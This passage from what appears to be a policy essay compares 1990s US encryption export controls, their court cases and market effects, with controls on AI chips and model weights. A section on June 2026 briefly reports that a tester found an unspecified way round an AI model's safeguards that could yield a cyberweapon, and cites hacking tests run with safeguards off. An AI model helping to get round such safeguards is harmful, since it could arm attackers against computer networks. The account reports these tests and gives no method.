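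The judges might still have upheld the rule if it had placed strict limits on officials, but they found hardly any. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline did not apply if they referred the application to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The majority stressed that its decision was narrow, writing, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." It took no position on object code, the form in which companies such as Microsoft sold most of their software. Its objections to the licensing procedure also left room for one with clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court. The judges left Patel's order intact, including the parts about encryption devices and technology, because they could not separate source code from the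 rest without rewriting the regulations. But that order protected the publication of Bernstein's work and did not let software companies in general export encryption.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought that most people who exported source code wanted to provide a working encryption tool rather than to communicate ideas. He accepted that Bernstein might be an exception and would have let him argue that applying the rules to him was unlawful. Judge Myron Bright voted with the majority but saw some merit in Nelson's view, and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to consider the case.

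On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced the new encryption policy, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion, which then no longer bound any court (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The larger panel never heard the case. After the January 2000 rules came out, the case went back to the original three judges and eventually to Patel. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his source code online.

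Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer assured Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of them, and that researchers working together at conferences need not report every change to an algorithm. A year later, Patel dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return to court if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement" (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

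The third case produced the ruling that survived. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code was "inherently functional".

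The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, three judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They did not strike down the export rules. They wrote that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, and that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did. They sent the case back to the district court, which would first have to decide whether Junger could challenge the January 2000 rules.

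The district court never answered that question, because Junger settled. In a comment reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he said he had not wanted to risk losing the appeals court's ruling, although he still considered the new rules constitutionally doubtful. He accused the government of escaping such cases by promising not to enforce the law as written. The government's promises to Patel fit that description. Earlier in Karn's and Bernstein's cases, it had changed the rules instead.

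The ruling in Junger's favor binds federal courts in only four states, and it protects source code because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. Nvidia could not use it to challenge a ban on exporting chips, because chips are not used that way.

### What stayed controlled

Under the new rules of January 2000, the general requirement for an encryption export licence still applied to every country but Canada, but exporters who met the conditions of a licence exception no longer needed one. This exception explains why the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) said that companies could export any encryption product to customers outside government without a licence, while the Sixth Circuit wrote in April 2000 that most encryption software in electronic form still needed one.

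A company still had to submit a new product for technical review before exporting it, and the government could ask for more information or more time. If the product used keys longer than 64 bits, the company generally had to report its foreign sales afterwards. Anyone who let others read source code freely but charged for its commercial use needed approval before selling a licence to a foreign customer.

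Foreign governments remained the most heavily restricted customers outside the seven excluded countries. Governments outside the 23 countries covered by the October rule could freely buy retail products but generally needed an American licence for anything more specialised. State-owned telephone companies and internet providers could also use the exception, unless they wanted a non-retail product for services specific to government. Products designed to protect large communications networks did not count as retail, no matter how widely they sold. Diffie and Landau note that such networks are the NSA's main targets and describe the rules as a clever compromise between business and the intelligence agencies.

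Because China was not among the seven excluded countries, the January 2000 rules let an American company sell a Chinese bank or manufacturer encryption of any strength once the product had passed its review. The Chinese government could also buy the retail versions. One House committee had proposed making it a crime to transfer encryption stronger than 56 bits to the Chinese military, but the proposal was part of the SAFE Act, which never became law.

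Encryption designed for military use has remained on the munitions list. The relaxation of civilian controls also lasted. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

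## Why the encryption controls were lifted, and whether they had failed

The Clinton administration relaxed its encryption controls while people were still arguing about whether the controls worked. Software companies said foreigners could buy strong encryption from hundreds of suppliers outside the United States. Supporters of the controls replied that few people abroad used encryption and that American products dominated the market. Several groups studied the market between 1993 and 1999, and most had a stake in the findings.

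### Counting foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American computer-security company, began listing the world's encryption products in April 1993. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the foreign part of the list. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby, paid part of the cost. The researchers, from George Washington University and the company's former research division, asked for tips on mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. In three weeks they found 149 more foreign products, which brought the foreign total to 805 from 35 countries.

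At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used one of five algorithms that allow keys longer than 56 bits. Many of the others still used 56-bit DES. The researchers thought that foreign products were on average as good as American ones, though they had found bad products in both groups. They based this judgement on products they had bought or downloaded over the years and described no systematic tests. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), Trusted Information Systems at one point had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves.

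The council's panel read some of those brochures and manuals and found elementary mistakes. One British program accepted a single character as a key. A Danish one used DES but limited which characters people could type, so many users would have had keys effectively shorter than 40 bits. American software was not obviously better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography needed less than two hours to open files protected by four of eight popular American programs.

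After industry complained about the controls, the Commerce Department and the NSA studied the foreign competition. They finished the study in July 1995 and published a declassified version the following January. Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, told a Senate committee that Commerce had collected reports from 31 American embassies while NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign programs. The NSA had an obvious interest in finding that foreign products were poor, and it did find that some were less secure than their makers claimed. But customers usually couldn't tell, so a foreign company could win a sale by labeling its program "DES", whether or not the program was as secure as the label suggested. The department's press release, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*, includes both this point and the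 study's main finding, that American software still dominated world markets.

That dominance was greatest in general-purpose software such as word processors and databases. Reinsch said that American companies made the overwhelming majority of such programs that included encryption, and that the controls' effect on them had been "minimal so far". Buyers chose these programs for their main features rather than their encryption. But British, German and Israeli firms competed strongly in products sold specifically for security, and many American companies sold only at home because nobody abroad would pay for a security product with weak encryption. In about half the countries, local sources believed that the controls had reduced the American share of the market.

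Both studies could be right, because a list of products does not show how many people use each one. Hundreds of specialised foreign programs could exist while most of the world's office workers used American software with weak encryption or none. The office workers mattered more to the NSA. As the National Research Council explained, people use encryption much less when they have to install a separate program for it, so such programs hindered eavesdropping less than encryption built into software people already had.

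### Lost sales and a German bank supplier

Nobody managed to measure how much business the controls cost American companies. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The low estimate, several hundred million dollars a year, counted only products sold for security. The high estimate, many tens of billions, counted all hardware and software that might include encryption. If a foreign bank rejected an office program because its encryption was weak, the seller lost the price of the whole program, though encryption was only a small part of it. Customers who never approached an American company left no record of a lost sale.

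Commerce sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies and got 36 replies, which Reinsch called disappointing. He concluded that many companies were unwilling or unable to quantify the harm. But some companies told the National Research Council in confidence that they were afraid officials would hold open criticism of the controls against them when they applied for licences. The low response is therefore poor evidence that the harm was small.

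The best-documented case of a foreign company that profited from the controls is Brokat, a German supplier of internet banking software. A presidential advisory committee on encryption, with members from industry, universities and law enforcement, described it in a September 1998 report, which Hoffman and colleagues reprint. Brokat had barely existed four years earlier, but by 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. It entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. American rules were lenient towards products designed only for banking, but this did not help Netscape because its browser was a general-purpose product.

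Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue. This worried the committee more than the lost encryption sales did, because it meant that a company could use strong encryption to win a customer and then sell that customer everything else. The committee also warned that counting foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' effect. It called the controls a serious factor in the market but not the only one, and internet banking was the only field it could cite where a foreign company had used stronger encryption to win customers this way.

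Even there, the American browsers stayed in use. Brokat advertised that its software could "top up" a weak American browser for the length of a banking session, and the Irish-British firm Baltimore Technologies sold a similar product. Other foreign companies added strong encryption to American programs by arrangement with the American makers, which let some of those makers get round the rules. James Lewis's claim that foreign companies were displacing American ones fits Brokat and some makers of specialised security products, but not browsers or office software, where foreign firms often made their money by strengthening American products that the export rules had weakened.

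Check Point, an Israeli company, is a weaker example for Lewis than its market share suggests. It was the leading seller of firewalls, programs that block unwanted network traffic, with 23% of the market in 1997. But in early 1999 it earned 45% of its revenue in the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

American companies had better grounds for worrying about the future. The National Research Council noted that companies rarely replace software they have built their operations around, so a sale lost in the internet's early years might stay lost for a long time. In January 1999 Indian defence researchers warned that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on, and an Indian government agency said it might require the country's banks to buy Indian security software. The policy of promoting key recovery did further damage, as local governments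 and competitors told European customers that all American encryption contained a back door. An Estonian firm, Cybernetica, advertised that its own products had none.

### Why the government gave way

The clearest reason in the documents for lifting the encryption controls is electronic commerce, along with pressure from the companies and members of Congress who argued for it. The next clearest is allied governments' looser rules, which directly explain the last big change, in July 2000. Foreign encryption products and cheap codebreaking mattered mostly because they strengthened the commercial argument. The court cases probably affected little beyond how the controls treated source code.

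The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) lists the policy's aims, starting with electronic commerce, followed by law enforcement, national security and privacy. Officials had talked about balancing these interests for years, so the list doesn't explain why the balance shifted. A public change of mind about the danger doesn't explain it either. Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about the threat from encryption in July, as McCullagh's *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999) pointed out the day after the announcement. Yet she and the deputy secretary of defence took part in announcing the new policy, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999).

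In between, pressure in Congress had reached its height. Industry and privacy groups had lobbied members for years, and five House committees had dealt with the SAFE Act over the administration's objections, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* recounts. Diffie and Landau believe that the administration gave in to avoid a law that would have taken the decision away from it, and the timing fits. Still, Congress could not easily have forced the change, because the bill's co-sponsors were a majority of the House but 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member voted.

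Diffie and Landau suggest two further motives. Vice President Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into products they could not export. Both motives are plausible, and the second would explain why the Defense Department accepted the change. But Diffie and Landau infer them from the interests involved rather than from any record of the decision.

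The growth of the internet best explains why all this pressure succeeded in 1999 and not earlier. Companies were already complaining in 1993, but when Commerce and the NSA did their study, encryption software made up only 1% to 3% of the software market, and most customers hadn't yet asked for it. The National Research Council's panel expected demand to surge as businesses moved onto networks, but admitted that market analysts had been predicting this for years. Once ordinary companies were selling and banking online, the controls affected far more than a few specialised firms. Diffie and Landau call the internet the most conspicuous cause of the reversal. They add that it helped to spread open-source software, which was written by loose groups of volunteers in many countries. If such a program left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it.

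Allied governments made the commercial problem worse. By 1996 Germany was approving exports of 56-bit products to nearly every country. Canada, and apparently Britain, freed them too, without asking for the promises about key recovery that the United States demanded. German officials could take two or three months to license a new product. But German companies knew that the licence would come, according to the 1998 advisory committee, so they could promise delivery to a customer before they had it, which American companies often could not do.

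The Clinton administration tried to fix this by getting the Wassenaar members to tighten their rules. In 1999, a report for the European Parliament drew attention to ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. European governments became keener on strong encryption. When the European Union freed most of its encryption trade in June 2000, the United States matched it within weeks. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) gives coordination with the European rules as the reason, which is the plainest explanation officials give for any step in the relaxation.

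The availability of foreign encryption products had much less direct influence on policy than critics of the controls assumed. Trusted Information Systems had already found 450 such products when it briefed the National Research Council in the mid-1990s, but the government kept strict controls for several more years. Clinton's 1996 order allowed officials to ignore foreign availability. Foreign products mattered politically when they took customers from American companies, or when those companies could persuade Congress that this would soon happen.

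Codebreaking made a compromise much harder to find. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to find a 40-bit key in eight days. A few months later a student at MIT did the same with a single computer that cost $83,000. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but it would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key, so 56 bits still looked fairly safe. But by September 1998 someone had built a machine for $250,000 that could break 56-bit DES. The advisory committee wrote that this had "entirely discredited" DES for protecting valuable secrets.

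The administration freed 56-bit exports that same month, but the concession satisfied almost nobody. Officials could not settle the dispute by adding a few more bits, because any key weak enough for the NSA to break routinely was now too weak for customers who had heard about the machine. But cheap codebreaking does not explain why the government also gave up control of keys too long for any such machine to break.

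The courts had the narrowest effect. Diffie and Landau think the government feared a Supreme Court defeat in Bernstein's case and welcomed the chance to end the case by changing the rules. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in his favour still stood on the day of the 1999 announcement, so it may well have influenced the generous terms for source code that anyone could download. But the judges had taken no position on object code, so their ruling did not require the government to let Microsoft export 128-bit encryption.

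### Were the controls futile?

In September 1999 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published *Strong Cryptography*, a paper by the computer writer Arnold Reinhold. Reinhold (1999) listed websites where people could find strong encryption and wrote that it was "a simple matter of fact that export controls are futile". He argued that drug cartels that could bribe judges and run private airlines could surely download encryption software.

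Yet Reinhold also blamed the controls for delaying electronic commerce and for keeping encryption out of operating systems and computer chips. He partly blamed them for poor security at American nuclear weapons laboratories, because the laboratories used commercial software. He cited an Economic Strategy Institute estimate that the restrictions would cost the American economy between $37 billion and $96 billion over five years. If the controls did this much damage, they had an effect. Reinhold's two claims are compatible only if the controls failed to stop people who sought out encryption but kept many others from getting it by default.

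Better-placed observers reached a similar conclusion. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, wrote that the government's use of them had been "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption abroad and in the United States. Opponents had some reason to stress the domestic effect, since weak security for Americans was one of their main complaints. But Diffie and Landau also say that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, which is a large concession from opponents. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States.

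The National Research Council itself was more cautious. It agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world, and called their effect "nontrivial". The controls limited what American companies could sell, those companies made much of the world's software, and few foreign companies offered ordinary programs with encryption built in. But Americans hardly used encryption either, although they could legally buy it at any strength. The panel thought that the controls and people's indifference to security had both contributed to the delay, but it could not say how much.

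Delaying the ordinary use of encryption helped the NSA only if the delay affected people the agency wanted to listen to. Major powers developed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable for practical purposes, which the controls did not prevent. American companies could legally help them. RSA Data Security announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund encryption software written by Chinese government scientists, and the panel thought this software might be stronger than what RSA could easily export. The controls probably worked better against smaller governments and companies, which tended to buy what was on the market. How much the NSA learned because of the controls is secret, so outsiders cannot compare the intelligence gained with the business lost.

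After talking to senior government officials, the panel concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence the encryption that companies developed. Officials did not expect to hold encryption back forever, and senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read fewer communications in the long run. If the aim was delay, the end of the controls in 2000 does not show that they failed.

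The government's praise for its own controls is weak evidence that they worked. In 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that encryption controls "can be very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The law required the bureau to assess the controls' chances of success, so it was judging its own work. It was also describing the relaxed rules. In the 2000 financial year it processed 1,094 licence applications, of which it approved 842, refused 9 and returned the rest without a decision. In the same chapter it admitted that illegal exports were hard to detect, since software could travel over the internet and encryption often came inside other products.

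From early on, the controls failed to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption, and the most capable foreign governments did not need American products. But for years the controls kept strong encryption out of the software that most people used. The government abandoned them when the expected cost to American business had grown too large to defend in Congress or to impose while allies were loosening their own rules. Nobody ever showed with figures that the cost exceeded the benefit.

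PGP was spreading over the internet from 1991, and the government kept strict export limits for more than eight years afterwards. That timing weakens the case of critics who cite encryption to argue that leaks make a control collapse. The record better supports a narrower prediction, that a control will not last once it threatens a large and growing part of the exporter's own industry and other countries are willing to supply the same customers.

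## Why software is harder to hold back than chips

Anyone who downloaded PGP in 1991 could copy it for a million other people, but someone who smuggles an Nvidia H100 into China can't copy the chip. Many defenders of the chip controls think this difference is enough to defeat the comparison with encryption. In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger writes that encryption "was supposed to be controllable and is now everywhere" because copying it costs nothing, whereas governments can count chips, find them and withhold them.

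*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is unusually easy to govern because large amounts of it are easy to detect and measure, its owner can keep others from using it, and only a few companies supply it. Trained models are much harder to detect and measure. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file. Weights therefore share some properties with encryption and others with chips.

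| | Encryption program | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing |
| Can one unit serve everyone? | Yes, through copying | No | Yes, if users have chips to run the copies |
| Possible makers | Any skilled programmer | A few designers and fewer factories | A few companies, for the best models |
| Equipment needed to make it | A personal computer | One of the world's most advanced factories | Up to 100,000 AI chips |
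| Visibility of a shipment | Almost none | Some, though single chips are small | Very little |
| Time until out of date | Decades, if well designed | A few years | Often months |
| Protection as speech | Some, for source code | None | Unsettled |

Programs and chips differ most in who can make them. One programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote the encryption program PGP, and by 1999 buyers could choose from hundreds of foreign encryption products. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that print extremely fine circuits with ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think older machines could also produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently. Neither TSMC nor ASML is American, so the United States can use this bottleneck only while it can persuade or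 compel them to cooperate.

Defenders' claim that chips are easy to track is weaker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium, claims that because chips are physical objects, governments can know where they are and prevent smuggling. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, since it can cover several football fields and uses a lot of power. But a satellite photograph does not show who bought the chips inside or who is using them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip controls assume officials can check on buyers after a sale and notice when chips are diverted through third countries, but do not give them the means to do either. Renting is even harder to detect because the chips never move.

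The properties in the table determine how easily people can get a product, but not how many will try. Encryption controls lasted longer than those properties alone would suggest. They did not collapse as soon as PGP was on the internet, largely because most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Chinese AI developers know exactly which chips they want, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot count on the indifference that helped the NSA.

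### What 200,000 smuggled chips are worth

Imagine a country whose companies want 1,000,000 AI chips and cannot legally buy any. If smugglers bring in 200,000, they meet 20% of demand. If the companies wanted an encryption program instead, one smuggled copy would be enough, because it could be copied for every user, even if the number of users grew a thousandfold.

The smuggled chips also meet a smaller share of demand over time. Suppose the next generation is twice as fast and the companies want 1,000,000 of those. Demand, measured in old chips, has doubled to 2,000,000, so the 200,000 already in the country cover only 10% of it. After another doubling, they cover 5%. To keep covering 20%, smugglers have to bring in 100,000 chips of each new generation and risk getting caught every time, whereas someone leaking a program only has to succeed once.

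Critics can accept these calculations and reply that a country does not need to meet all its demand. Its government could reserve the 200,000 chips for the army, the intelligence services and one or two favoured companies. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so 200,000 would be enough for at least two such projects at once. Chips that arrive in small, mixed batches are harder to combine into one large system, but a determined government could probably do it.

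Whether the control has then failed depends on its aim. Smuggling 200,000 chips would defeat the November 2026 rule, which is meant to stop Chinese companies training advanced models on American chips at all. It would not defeat the January 2026 rule, which is meant only to keep the United States ahead in computing, because the side with five times as many chips could still run more experiments, train more models and serve more customers.

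Better algorithms complicate the example, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, 200,000 chips could do after about a year and a half what 1,000,000 could do at the start (log 5 divided by log 3 is 1.46). At the high end, this would take less than five months. The country with 1,000,000 chips benefits from the same improvements, so it stays ahead, but it cannot keep its rival from reaching any particular level for long. The calculation assumes that both countries learn of the improvements at the same time, and that these work as well on small stocks of chips as on large ones. If that is roughly right, a control that keeps out 80% of the chips delays the rival by months or a couple of years at any given level of ability. That delay could be valuable, for example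 for protecting computer networks against a new kind of attack, but it is a much smaller benefit than one might expect from an 80% cut.

Making chips also depends on information, which can spread. Spies can steal designs, engineers can change employers, and researchers publish much of what they learn. All of this helps Chinese companies design chips and perhaps get more out of the machines they have. But a company that stole the H100's design would still need a factory that could make the chip, whereas someone who stole an encryption program could run it on a computer they already owned.

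### Model weights are closer to encryption

Companies want AI chips to train and run models, and a trained model can be copied. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A country that cannot buy enough chips could therefore download an open model trained elsewhere or steal a private one. It could also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

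*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that open models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. According to the paper, controls work reasonably well on physical goods that officials can trace, but much less well on software that anyone can copy. Gretzinger, who thinks the chip controls work, agrees that no government can control open weights any longer.

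Critics and defenders of chip controls are sometimes arguing about different goods. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to uranium. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* replies that AI is starting to look "less like uranium and more like malware", and that policymakers should worry less about who gets chips and more about securing models where people use them. The malware comparison fits a model that anyone can download, but it is little help in judging whether China can get a million chips.

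Even for weights, the encryption comparison is imperfect. PGP ran on computers that people already had, but a large model needs AI chips, and serving millions of customers takes a great many. The chip controls therefore limit what a country can do with a stolen or downloaded model, though a small team of hackers or weapons designers might not need many chips. A model also goes out of date quickly, and as Gretzinger points out, having its weights does not give a country the means to train the next one.

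Only a few companies can train the best models, so a government that wants to control the weights has few places to watch. It could keep the weights from spreading for as long as those companies guard them well. After one leak, it would have much the same trouble containing them as officials had with PGP.

The companies could also try to invoke the speech rulings from the encryption cases. But those rulings protected source code as a way of exchanging ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. A court might well treat weights more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit expressly excluded from its ruling for Daniel Bernstein.

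### What the law tells officials to consider

The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to consider three things before they control an "emerging" or "foundational" technology: how far foreign countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad. In *AI Export Controls*, the law student Cremean (2025) applied this test to AI hardware and to AI software. She is sceptical of broad controls on either, but for different reasons.

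Hardware controls hold up fairly well against foreign development. American companies made about half of the world's semiconductor sales in 2023, and Chinese companies made 7%. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together made 94% of chipmaking equipment. China is catching up in some areas, but from far behind. AI software is a much worse candidate for controls because many capable models are already free to download.

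Cremean expects both chip and software controls to harm American development. China buys 31.4% of the world's semiconductors, and American companies supply more than half of those, so losing the market would cut the revenue that pays for research. These figures overstate the revenue at risk, though, because they cover all semiconductors, while the controls cover only the most advanced. With software controls, she worries more about losing collaboration than sales, because American AI companies depend on foreign researchers and on code that programmers around the world share and improve.

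The hardest question about chip controls is whether they limit the spread of chips, which depends heavily on allies. After the first rules in 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies sold chipmaking equipment to China in record quantities until their own governments imposed similar controls. Cremean also fears that Chinese companies will replace what they cannot buy. She quotes Tudor Brown, a former director of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, who expected the controls to slow China down "for two to five years, not 10". She thinks this makes the controls' benefits marginal, but someone who expects AI to transform military power within five years could use the same estimate to argue for them. She thinks software controls will usually fail because people can copy software and nobody can inventory it. She makes an exception for narrow, specialised programs with mainly military uses, such as software that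 finds targets in satellite images.

The encryption controls of the 1990s would have done badly on the first question, because there were hundreds of foreign encryption products. On the second, they put American sellers at a disadvantage and weakened security at home. The third is less clear, because the controls held back ordinary users but not determined ones. Chip controls therefore most resemble encryption controls in the harm to American industry, and differ most in what foreigners can already make.

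### The June 2026 controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the government put AI models themselves under export controls, restricting foreign access to two from the American developer Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and its more powerful sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests about hacking and biology.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, in any country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

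The two sides disagreed about the danger, as Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Like the officials who defended the encryption controls, this official wanted a delay, though a far shorter one.

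The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, it let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable, Quartz (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Fable was available again on 1 July.

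One of the two legal provisions that the Commerce Department cited lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies. That provision is in the same section of the Export Control Reform Act as the three considerations that Cremean discusses. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

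The order would have had a mixed result on foreign development, because foreigners could soon download a substitute, but a weaker one. A month after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model. British and American government testers measured its hacking abilities, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the results. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards turned off, got to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the best American models in six or seven.

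Several commentators saw a repeat of the crypto wars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns. It also objected that the government had singled out one company without clear and fair standards. The Ninth Circuit made a similar complaint in Bernstein's case, that officials could refuse a licence more or less as they pleased. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on hacking software, compared the order on Anthropic's models to those controls instead. Adopted in 2013, they were worded so broadly that they also covered the work of people defending networks, and she thought the order would do similar harm.

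Americans lost out in both cases. In the 1990s many of them ended up with the version of Netscape's browser that had weak encryption, and in June 2026 they lost access to both models because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

But the order succeeded where the encryption controls had failed, because Fable's weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic and its partners. PGP was a file on its users' own computers, where officials could not delete it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back without seeing the weights or the code. Whoever runs the servers can end that access at any time. In this respect, a model on a company's servers is easier to control than a chip, which its maker cannot recall once it is in China. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June,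 the order three days later could not have retrieved the copies people had already downloaded.

Export law fits AI models awkwardly. Rozenshtein thinks it applies most clearly to the weights, but a control on sending weights abroad would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, who never received them. To cut off those users, the government had to treat access as an export, which broke with the bureau's long-standing position on remote use, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government could argue that access lets a user extract much of a model's ability from its answers alone, through distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, and the regulations still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An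 American company with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

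## Earlier controls on computers, satellites and Soviet trade

Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so controls on other physical goods may be better precedents than encryption. The closest precedent is the controls on computers. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries, and by the early 1990s American exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set speed. James Lewis considers these controls a failure. Official reviews from the time partly support him, but they also criticize the government for relaxing the rules without enough evidence.

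### A speed limit that rose almost a thousandfold

The limit was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which exporters calculated from a machine's design rather than by timing the machine on real work. The main worry was weapons. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. A country building its first simple bomb could use personal computers.

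From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, and Iran, Iraq and Libya could get almost nothing. China, Russia, India, Israel and about 46 others were in the third tier. Until 2000, the performance limit for this tier was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, shows how the civilian limit rose:

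| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once every ten months over the eight years to 2002, with most of the increase in the last two years. If it had only kept up with chips that doubled in speed every 18 months, it would have risen about fortyfold. It rose faster partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine, and officials based the limit on what they expected the market to sell. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be common within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. In mid-1999 a Chinese company still needed a licence for any computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS. By 2004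 a new desktop computer was rated between 6,000 and 12,000.

Some computers reached weapons laboratories anyway. A Russian nuclear weapons centre obtained at least 16 IBM computers without the required licence, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved the computers to a commercial centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute, which had to send it back. American officials could not easily look for other cases, because China allowed no checks until 1998 and then decided when they happened. By January 2002 more than 700 checks had still not been done.

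### What the auditors found

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), published several reports on the computer controls between 1998 and 2002. *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (GAO, 1998) found hardly any foreign companies that could supply third-tier countries such as China. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, but two of them said they had sold nothing to third-tier countries. One German company had made a few sales there. China's own best confirmed machines ran at about 2,500 MTOPS and used American technology. No American company could name a sale it had lost to a foreign rival in these countries.

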